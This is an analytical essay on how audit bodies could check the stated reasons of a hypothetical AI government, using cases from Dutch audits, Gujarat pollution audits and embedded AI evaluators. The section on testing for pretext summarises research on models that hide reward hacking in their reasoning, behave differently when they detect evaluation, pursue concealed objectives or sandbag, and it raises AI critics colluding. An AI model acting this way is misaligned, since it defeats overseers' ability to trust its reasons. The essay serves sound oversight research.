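# Institutional designs for verifying an AI government's justifications

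## What it means to check an AI government's reasons

Governments in constitutional states give reasons for their decisions, which courts, auditors, journalists and the people affected can then test. A benefits office that turns down a claim sends a letter with the grounds, for example, and a ministry that plans a dam publishes a case for it. Government agencies already use machine learning in their work. *Beyond Transparency*, by the political theorist Pamuk, cites a survey in which 45 percent of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with it. In an AI government, AI systems would make public decisions, or in practice settle them, and would also state the reasons, some of which few people could have worked out. No country is governed this way today, although Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. What we know about checking such a government comes from public audit, courts,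 benefit agencies, citizen panels, complexity theory and experiments with AI models, and it applies only in part.

An imaginary AI administration decides 1,000,000 disability claims a year and sends each claimant written reasons. It also proposes a single flood-defence plan for a river basin, with a rationale of about a million small steps, including rainfall estimates, soil tests, cost comparisons and judgments about which districts to protect first. About 260 full-time officials could reread a year's claims at half an hour each, though that would use up much of the saving from automation. One person reading the flood plan's rationale at a step a minute, eight hours each working day, would need almost nine years.

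Errors also do different damage in the two tasks. Suppose the system goes wrong once in every 100,000 operations, independently each time. Across a year's million claims, it makes about ten wrong decisions, and the rest are unaffected. In the flood plan, it makes about ten faulty steps, and if the conclusion depends on every step, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000,000, or roughly 1 in 22,000. In a real plan, many steps could be wrong without changing the outcome, but someone still has to find out which steps those are.

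### Why a public would want reasons it can check

A justification, or rationale, consists of the reasons officially given for a decision: the facts, the inferences from them, and the values or legal standards applied. Pamuk distinguishes justifying an outcome by appeal to a norm from explaining what caused it. For example, "The model gave little weight to the physiotherapist's letter" explains why a claimant got nothing. "The rules require that the claimant be unable to walk 50 metres, and the clinic measured 300" justifies that outcome if both statements are true.

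The best-known argument that citizens must be able to follow such reasoning comes from the legal scholar Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*. By "algocracy" he means a system of governance organised around computer algorithms, which structure and constrain what people can do within it; he does not mean machines that seize power. His concern is legitimacy, the property that public decisions need if they are to coerce people rightfully. Some theorists locate legitimacy purely in good outcomes, others purely in fair procedures, and Danaher takes a mixed view in which both count. He then borrows a problem from the philosopher David Estlund. If good outcomes confer legitimacy, and some group is better than everyone else at finding them, it seems to follow that this group should rule. Estlund resists that conclusion on the ground that rulers owe people reasons they can understand. Danaher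 applies the same test to algorithms:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but no human could keep track of the barcodes and the free space, so nobody can find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks public administration could gradually end up in the same condition as it adopts one useful system after another.

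The first premise is the moral claim; the second concerns how systems happen to be built, and engineers might build better ones. Danaher argues that a state which coerces people as moral equals must let them scrutinise the factors it relies on. This is his answer to the objection that people need only a rough description, such as that a tax algorithm picks out likely evaders. He does not ask that everyone understand every parameter, and he does not recommend removing the systems. Algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and careful designers might remove some of the implicit bias of human officials. He ends up pessimistic because he values both these benefits and people's ability to scrutinise decisions, and doubts that any single remedy, including a right to human review, would preserve both.

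Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to further wrongs, namely violations of the public's rights and of what decision-makers owe to the public. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense, so anyone who thinks their rule is illegitimate needs a new argument. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, also rejects a blanket objection, holding that algorithmic power can be properly exercised if it has justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and rests with those who have the authority to use it.

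Another route to legitimacy requires very little understanding. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, which they can judge from its track record alone. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the most promising path for AI rule but sees two difficulties when the system is far more capable than the people it governs. Its interventions change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise, and it can anticipate and shape the measures by which people would judge it. Even with a more modest system, a track record is much more useful for disability decisions, which produce a million results a year plus appeals, than for a flood-defence plan, which may have to wait decades for the storm that tests it.

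These replies weaken Danaher's claim that citizens must comprehend the procedure itself, but checking is still necessary. If what matters is whether an AI government violates people's rights, somebody has to be able to detect the violations, and a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit will often have only the stated reasons to go on. Even if Volkov is right that a model owes the public nothing, the ministers who put it in charge still have obligations to the public.

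### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Danaher calls his worry "opacity", which he defines as potential incomprehensibility to human reasoning. Rost separates the two terms, which is better because the problems have different remedies. In Rost's usage, reasoning is opaque if people cannot see it but could follow it if someone disclosed it, and incomprehensible if they could not follow it even with full disclosure. Rost considers opacity an engineering problem and only incomprehensibility a structural failure of legitimacy.

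COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is an example of opacity alone. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, with mandatory warnings about its limits. The tool is a simple statistical model that any competent analyst could follow, but its developer kept the workings a trade secret, and Rost recounts that the court could not compel disclosure. The opacity, supposedly the solvable problem, therefore remained for reasons unrelated to engineering.

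Rost expects a government far more capable than its citizens to be normally incomprehensible to them. If its advantage comes from thinking in ways that humans cannot, then forcing it to reason in human terms would remove that advantage. But this argument doesn't adequately separate finding an answer from checking one, which can be much easier. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long can defeat the best computers, yet anyone with a simple program can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they are right. How many government decisions can be checked this way is an open question. A soil calculation may be checkable, but a judgment about how people will behave after an evacuation order probably isn't.

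The flood plan fits neither term well. An engineer could follow any one of its steps, and the administration could publish all of them, but nobody would have enough years to read the whole plan. In Rost's terms, it resembles a 200-page judicial opinion, which is difficult but accessible in principle to a diligent reader, except that the plan is far longer. Danaher describes something similar, where new algorithms are added to old ones until taking the whole system apart would take enormous time and labour. This intermediate condition is the most hopeful one for institutional design, because people can divide a long argument among themselves or have someone direct them to the step that matters.

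### Four ways a justification can fail

First, a justification may state false facts. The letter to a disabled claimant might cite a walking test that never took place, or the flood plan might use the height an embankment had before it subsided. A verifier, meaning any person, body or AI system that checks a justification, cannot find these errors by reading the document alone and needs outside evidence, such as the medical file or a surveyor's measurement.

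In other cases the facts are right but the inference is invalid, meaning the conclusion does not follow from them. For example, the administration may notice that a claimant cooks her own meals and infer that she can stand for eight hours at a till. This failure is the easiest for a careful reader to detect without special access, though it is hard to find among a million steps.

A justification with correct facts and sound logic can still fail because it rests on unacceptable values. A flood plan that ranks districts by the market value of the property it would save will give the richest districts the most protection, even if its calculations are correct. Pamuk describes a real case from the United Kingdom, where the government used an algorithm to assign grades after the pandemic cancelled school-leaving exams. The algorithm based grades partly on each school's past results. Almost 40 percent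 of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. In Pamuk's account, the algorithm broke no law and had proper authorisation. The public rejected it as unfair, and both the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. Technical expertise alone cannot settle whether containing grade inflation justified these effects on students.

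The last failure is pretext, where the stated reason is not the one that produced the decision. Every sentence in a pretextual justification may still be true, valid and acceptable. The standard human example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found the decision "reasonable and reasonably explained" by five votes to four. A different majority of five, which shared only Chief Justice Roberts with the first, found that the explanation seemed contrived and sent the matter back to the Commerce Department.

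The evidence for that second finding came from outside the justification. The government gave the trial court a record of the materials behind the decision. It later added a memo in which Ross acknowledged that he had been considering the question much earlier and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, and the parties eventually agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Those pages showed that Ross had begun working to restore the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but considered it his job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office at the Justice Department before the voting-rights idea came up. The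 Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General, and it later declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The U.S. Supreme Court restated the ordinary rule that a court reviews the reasons an agency gave at the time, on the existing record, and may not reject them merely because the agency also had other reasons. A court may inquire into officials' actual thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Thomas, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He feared that political opponents would now allege pretext against every decision they disliked.

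The case carries over to an AI government, except that a pretext could leave less evidence. The pretext in this case came to light because people in several offices had to write to one another to arrange it. A single AI system that both decides and drafts the reasons has no colleagues to persuade, so it leaves no such correspondence unless its designers make it keep records of its working. Even then, the records might not reflect what drove the decision. Experiments with AI models provide some evidence on this question.

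### Whether the stated reason has to be the real one

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for real reasons. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that AI guidelines should ask for justifiability in place of transparency. An algorithm is transparent if people can inspect its inner workings, and justifiable if it can help them understand why a decision is correct. Muralidharan and Savulescu claim that justifiability better serves the goals people usually cite for transparency: fair procedure, trust, and the chance to contest a decision or plan around it. For example, an algorithm might distribute health care by expected medical spending, as a stand-in for medical need. Full transparency would show how it calculates spending, but patients would still not know whether the care goes to those who need it most, or whether need was the right criterion.

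In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They say that decisions by AI need normative reasons. They point out that appeal judges review the reasons a trial judge wrote down and leave aside what may really have swayed him, such as an old loyalty to prosecutors. People also trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because they trust the institutions that tested it. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

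This seems right for false facts, invalid inferences and unacceptable values, since testing the stated reasons on their merits exposes each of those failures. But it offers no protection against pretext. Suppose the disability system has learned to refuse people who are unlikely to appeal. Each refusal letter cites a genuine gap in the medical evidence and would survive review on its own, but the system pays claimants who have the same gap and look likely to appeal. Every letter gives a normative reason of the proper kind, yet the administration is still cheating people. Appeal courts can ignore motives partly because thousands of judges have different ones, whereas a single system would repeat the same hidden motive across a million cases.

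A second weakness is that an AI system able to write a persuasive argument for any decision will also write one for wrong decisions. Defenders of justifiability concede that people may fall for bad arguments, but answer that reliability is needed as well as justifiability, and that people are better at spotting errors in someone else's reasoning than at producing sound reasoning themselves. That may be true of a colleague's reasoning, but it is an empirical question whether it remains true when the other party argues far better than the reader.

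Pamuk goes in another direction and asks for reasons about the system as a whole. She lists five things that officials could justify:

- why a particular case received the decision it did;
- why the decision rule is a good one;
- why the system aims at the measure it does;
- how, and how well, its makers trained it to meet that aim;
- what it does to the distribution of benefits and burdens across society.

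Most technical work on explaining AI addresses the first two. Telling a claimant what she would have to change to get a different decision may help her, but it teaches her to comply with a rule she cannot question. Publishing the model's details mostly empowers the experts who can read them. Pamuk would concentrate on the last three, where the choices are political and ordinary people can contest them. For the disability system, the central choice is how many entitled people the administration will wrongly refuse in order to avoid paying one who is not entitled, and that number does not appear in any individual letter.

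Pamuk's example of openness without such a justification is a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores the risk to a child at home. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. In her view, officials never defended their aims and trade-offs in a forum open to the affected families.

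Reasons for a whole system cannot replace reasons for each case, because a claimant can lose her benefit by mistake even under a fair policy. Pamuk also relies on human officials to give the justification and on a public able to punish them for it, as British students and parents did over grades. In an AI government, the system might also draft that justification, which would then need checking like any other.

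### Four designs and two tests

Four arrangements for doing the checking have enough theory or practice behind them to compare:

- Expert audit bodies employ specialists with legal access to the files, the data and the AI systems themselves, and publish what they find.
- AI critics are AI systems whose assigned job is to attack an official rationale, so that a human judge need examine only the points in dispute.
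- Citizen assemblies bring together ordinary people, chosen by lottery to be representative, who hear evidence, deliberate and report on whether the official reasons are acceptable.
- Spot-checks take a random sample of decisions, examine each one closely, and use the errors found to estimate how many there are in the rest.

Each design adds a verifier, and people need a reason to trust it. An audit office can grow too close to the government it audits, and whoever briefs a citizen assembly can steer it. If a second body checks the first, people need a reason to trust the second too. This is the regress of trust, and a design passes the test only if the regress stops at a point people have good reason to accept.

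The other test concerns what happens when the AI systems involved go wrong together. They might collude. For example, a critic assigned to attack the flood plan could hold back its best objection because it and the planning system both do better if the plan passes. They might also share errors without cooperating. If the planning system and the auditors' software learned from the same faulty soil survey, both will accept the same unsafe embankment, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Human institutions face this danger too, but Rost argues that it grows with the gap in ability, as checks stop failing independently of one another.

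## Expert audit bodies

Most states already have a national audit office, which auditors call a supreme audit institution, to check what the government says about its own work. These offices are separate from the ministries, have legal powers to see files, and usually report to parliament. They first audited government finances and later began to audit the results of policy as well. An expert audit body for an AI government would also audit the reasons the government gives for its decisions.

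### How an audit proceeds

An audit starts from a mandate, a legal duty or power to examine something. Every year the Netherlands Court of Audit examines the annual reports of the Dutch ministries. In *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, Irrgang (2021) described the aim as assessing each minister's accountability for spending, operational management and policy results. This mandate covers the algorithms a ministry uses, but it doesn't clearly cover whether the reasons a ministry gives in a single letter are true. A parliament that wants auditors to check an AI government's justifications should write that duty into law.

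The auditors then need a right of access to files, databases and staff, and in this case also to the AI system, its instructions, training data and logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of access to AI systems and proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. Under the same rule, a ministry that withheld its logs without adequate justification would get a worse report.

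Next, auditors need criteria to measure a decision against. The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote an assessment framework after consulting many government organisations. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presented the framework as a way to detect potential weaknesses in how agencies use algorithms. Criteria for the disability administration would include the legal test for entitlement, the quality of evidence a refusal requires, and a tolerable rate of wrongful refusals. If ministers have never stated that rate, auditors who set it themselves are making policy.

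Auditors spend most of their time on testing. They read documentation, interview staff, run the system on their own cases and compare its factual claims with outside evidence, such as the clinic's record of a walking test. They then send draft findings to the ministry, which can correct factual errors and add context. Brundage and colleagues would allow these replies only at fixed points, so that the audited body cannot bargain over the conclusions, and would put its objections on record along with the auditors' answers. The Netherlands Court of Audit already does something similar in *Understanding algorithms*, which has a chapter with the responsible minister's response, followed by the Court's afterword.

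Audit offices can rarely order a ministry to do anything, so their findings get their force from publication. The Netherlands Court of Audit tracks the response to its recommendations, and its Progress Monitor for 2023 showed that ministers or state secretaries had acted on 71 percent of them. That is a respectable share for a body that relies on persuasion, though more than a quarter led to no action.

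State auditors seldom examine a long written argument as such, but an evaluator of AI companies recently did. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models, reviewed a section of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on the catastrophic risk those models might pose by automating research. METR published an original and an updated review, listed the differences between them, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material from an earlier review: five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor of the flood plan would probably work similarly, reading the argument, requesting the supporting material and reporting where the argument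 falls short.

### What state auditors have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit has done some of the most concrete work on government algorithms. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covered systems that sent traffic fines to the right address, awarded housing benefits, and decided whether applicants were medically fit to drive. Three of the nine systems met every basic requirement, including the driver-fitness system, which makes partly automated decisions that matter a good deal to applicants.

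The other six failed. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. Two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what, and six of the nine did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The state secretary for digitisation promised action, but the Court called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying".

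According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the auditors chose the nine algorithms through a risk analysis rather than at random. The two-thirds failure rate therefore applies only to those nine and can't be used to estimate how many of the government's other algorithms fail.

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. The organisations did not know whether 35 percent of the systems in use were meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set a goal in advance. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems, and only 5 percent of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. The Court also saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk, since new European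 rules put extra conditions on high-risk ones. Because the organisations reported on themselves, the real figures may be worse. However, about two thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) put the number in regular use at only 120.

In March 2026, EUROSAI, the European association of supreme audit institutions, published a wider audit, *Parallel Audit on AI*, which combined work by twelve national audit offices under Israel's lead. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the auditors asked their governments more than 92 questions on nine topics, though not every office got an answer to every question. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. All twelve had a body responsible for AI oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. Agencies did not consistently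 build monitoring into their AI projects, and where they measured results, they often measured efficiency but neglected service quality, model performance and risk.

EUROSAI's audit examined how prepared governments were and did not test the reasons behind decisions. Its findings are still relevant to an AI government, because an auditor checking whether a system's reasons are sound depends heavily on records the agency should have kept, and in much of Europe agencies aren't keeping them.

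Dutch justice inspectors examined substance more closely in February 2026, when they reviewed algorithms that the probation service used in some 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether someone would reoffend (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). Judges relied on the resulting reports for sentencing and early release. The inspectors found that since 2018 the service had swapped two formulas in one tool, Oxrec, using the one for convicted people on suspects and the one for suspects on convicted people. The tool also ignored serious psychological problems, did not properly account for drug use, and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases it underestimated the risk. The service stopped using the algorithms.

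For about eight years, judges received risk estimates with a false basis, which a check of the formula would have exposed in an afternoon. Researchers had warned the ministry in 2020 about Oxrec's use of postcodes, but that was a different problem. Finding the swap required access, a reason to look and enough statistical training to recognise the error, but not superhuman ability.

### How much an auditor sees

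Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Access and duration | What auditors can detect | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to one system and some internal documents; a few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Most of what the company tells them |
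| 2, moderate | Partial view of the system's workings, logs, decision records, staff interviews; months | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice | That the areas they sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Full view of all models and authority to examine any process or decision; several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
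| 4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks |

They recommend level 1 as a floor for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They estimate, with much uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Those sums are small next to a national benefits budget, so scarce expertise would limit a state auditor more than money would.

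A level 2 audit of the disability administration would let auditors repeat the ministry's own accuracy tests and confirm that the model they tested is the one that writes the letters. It would do little against a ministry determined to hide something. Pretext is a form of concealment, so the currently practicable levels handle it worst, and it is also the hardest failure to detect from documents. In an AI government, the AI system might mislead the ministers as well as the auditors. Brundage and colleagues do include a check at level 2 for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

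They also warn about "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the component they examined but wrong about the whole system. An agency may run several versions of a model and show auditors the best-behaved one. Or it may change the model's instructions after the audit. A small edit telling the disability system to "treat missing evidence as adverse" could alter thousands of outcomes. They propose a certificate that lists the conditions it depends on and lapses when those conditions change.

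### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access is of little use if auditors are reluctant to report what they find. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client. They call for public disclosure of financial ties and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditor and audited company. They also say that auditors' pay must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring the next contract. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which perform such assessments, so some of the people proposing these rules would be subject to them.

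The best evidence that these rules matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must be audited every year and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under different rules. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants (called "back-checks"). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

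Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, when the true share was 59 percent. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same audit firms reported more accurately under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement came from the incentives and didn't require more honest people. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

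The trial tested the changes as a package, so we can't know from it how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. It also concerned a quantity that any competent technician could measure again the next week. The trial is a close parallel for catching false facts in an AI government's justifications, such as a wrong walking test result or embankment height, and a legislature should take its lesson seriously there. But no instrument can back-check an auditor's opinion that the flood plan's reasoning is sound.

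A state audit office avoids the worst of the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat because the ministries it audits don't hire it. But it still depends on the state for its budget and senior appointments, which raises the question of who oversees the auditors.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, two AI companies let outside evaluators work on their premises. These arrangements are the closest precedent for auditors who would work inside an AI administration. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for them. Outside testers have often seen only a model's final version, shortly before release, but some of the gravest risks arise earlier, when the company uses the model internally. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, which nobody can test from outside.

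Anthropic went further on access when it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR would have employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping confidential information from other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It did so, although it found some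 of them hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

OpenAI started more narrowly. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one agreement in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, their raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

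Transluce controls its own text, but OpenAI can review the report before release and request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer, four-month stay by a team of six, again with restricted access and a right to explain the limits of the work publicly. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to allow any definite finding.

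Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, and safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it broke the pledge but welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

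The main difference from a state auditor is that these evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them, and the company can narrow the terms next time. Funding is also unsettled. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

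A legislature could fix most of this by statute for an AI administration, but redaction would remain difficult. Disability files contain medical histories, and a flood plan may reveal where a dam is weakest, so auditors would sometimes have to ask the public to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Auditors' right to say that a finding rests on material they cannot show seems to be the least the public should accept in return.

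### Testing for pretext

Even if an AI system leaves no paper trail like the one in the census case, auditors can give it the same case again with one fact changed. They can't do this with a minister. In the census case, nobody could test what the Secretary of Commerce would have decided without the Voting Rights Act.

Suppose a disability benefits system refuses people who are unlikely to appeal, and cites gaps in their medical evidence as the reason. An auditor can start by testing that reason. She adds the missing evidence to a refused file and runs the case again. If the system still refuses but cites a different gap, the first gap may not have been the real reason. One such result proves little, because a decision can have two sufficient grounds, but thousands would be hard to explain innocently.

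She can also test for a suspected hidden reason. For example, a covering letter from a welfare-rights adviser suggests that the claimant will appeal, but says nothing about how far the claimant can walk. The auditor runs 2,000 files twice, once with such a letter and once without. AI systems vary somewhat from run to run, so a few results will differ by chance, but those differences should go in either direction about equally often. Suppose 68 pairs differ, and in 60 of them the letter turned a refusal into an award. If each direction were equally likely, a split that lopsided towards awards would occur less than once in a billion trials. The auditor has then shown, without needing to understand the model, that a legally irrelevant fact affects decisions.

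The method can miss problems because the auditor must first suspect something, and because the system may still infer the original fact from a postcode or the claimant's prose style after the auditor changes it. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI has demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, which is a reason to mix altered files in with ordinary cases. The flood plan is harder to test this way because there is only one. Auditors could swap the property values of two districts and see whether the embankments move, but each run would produce a new plan with perhaps a million new steps, and many differences would have nothing to do with the swap.

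Researchers have used the same technique to measure whether AI models' stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

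Another experiment in the same work closely resembles the disability example. The researchers trained models in settings where they could earn a high score for a wrong answer by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. A system that an agency trained to keep successful appeals low could plausibly learn to do the same.

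Unfaithful reasoning is less common on ordinary questions without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and argued for each answer. This happened systematically in 13 percent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model, and in 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor who reads the chain of thought catches considerably more misbehaviour than one who sees only actions and outputs.

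Chains of thought are useful evidence, and an auditor should have a right to see them, but they don't establish what caused a decision. A refusal letter to a claimant is weaker evidence still, because the system writes it for an audience. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may differ. One of the four subjects of Apollo Research's OpenAI pilot is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable.

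An auditor with full access can also look inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. This explanation justified the answer but was false as an account of how the model computed it. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts, so an auditor could not rely on it in a particular claimant's case.

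Inspection did help in a trial that resembled an audit. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring system in its training would reward. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much the access helped, but the result supports giving auditors the training data, which ministries and their suppliers may be least willing to hand over. The researchers also planted the aim in this trial, and real hidden aims may be harder to detect.

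### Can less capable auditors check substance?

Auditors who understand less than the system they audit may end up checking its paperwork rather than its reasoning. Many of the Dutch court's 2022 findings concerned access lists, contracts and tests that nobody had run. EUROSAI's twelve governments could not find enough AI experts even for today's systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to "audit what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". An AI administration could keep perfect records, pass every procedural test and still reason badly in ways its auditors can't follow.

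Checking procedure is more useful than this objection implies, because an agency that can't tell whether its own system works shouldn't vouch for the system's reasons. The Oxrec case also suggests that many substantive errors now persist because of neglect. But the objection is about the future, and it gets stronger as the gap in ability widens.

The usual reply is that auditors can use tools, such as software that repeats the flood plan's calculations. If 99 percent of the million steps are calculations and the software confirms them, one person reading a step a minute could get through the remaining 10,000 judgments in about a month, instead of the nine years needed to read all million steps. But those judgments would be the hard steps, such as predicting how residents will respond to an evacuation order. Auditors could give them to an AI assistant, but it may make the same errors as the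 system it is checking.

Testing outcomes is a better reply because it doesn't require anyone to follow the reasoning. Auditors could have doctors re-examine 500 refused claimants without seeing the refusal letters, then count how many were entitled after all. The doctors may disagree, but auditors can measure that disagreement. For the flood plan, auditors could run the rainfall model on records of past storms and compare its predictions with the floods that followed. That would test part of the plan, but it would provide little evidence about storms worse than any on record, which are the ones the embankments are for.

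Auditors with both expertise and access may still not reach a clear answer. METR's evaluators at Anthropic had more access than most auditors will get, but they reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the company's own researchers were also significantly uncertain.

I therefore expect audit bodies to do well at catching false facts, and invalid inferences that software or outcomes can expose. They have a fair chance of detecting pretext in the disability system, where they can re-run thousands of cases, but a poor chance in the flood plan. On unacceptable values, they can show that the flood plan ranks districts by property prices, which officials may not have wanted to disclose, but training in statistics gives them no special authority to say whether the public should accept that ranking.

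## AI critics that attack official rationales: procedures and guarantees

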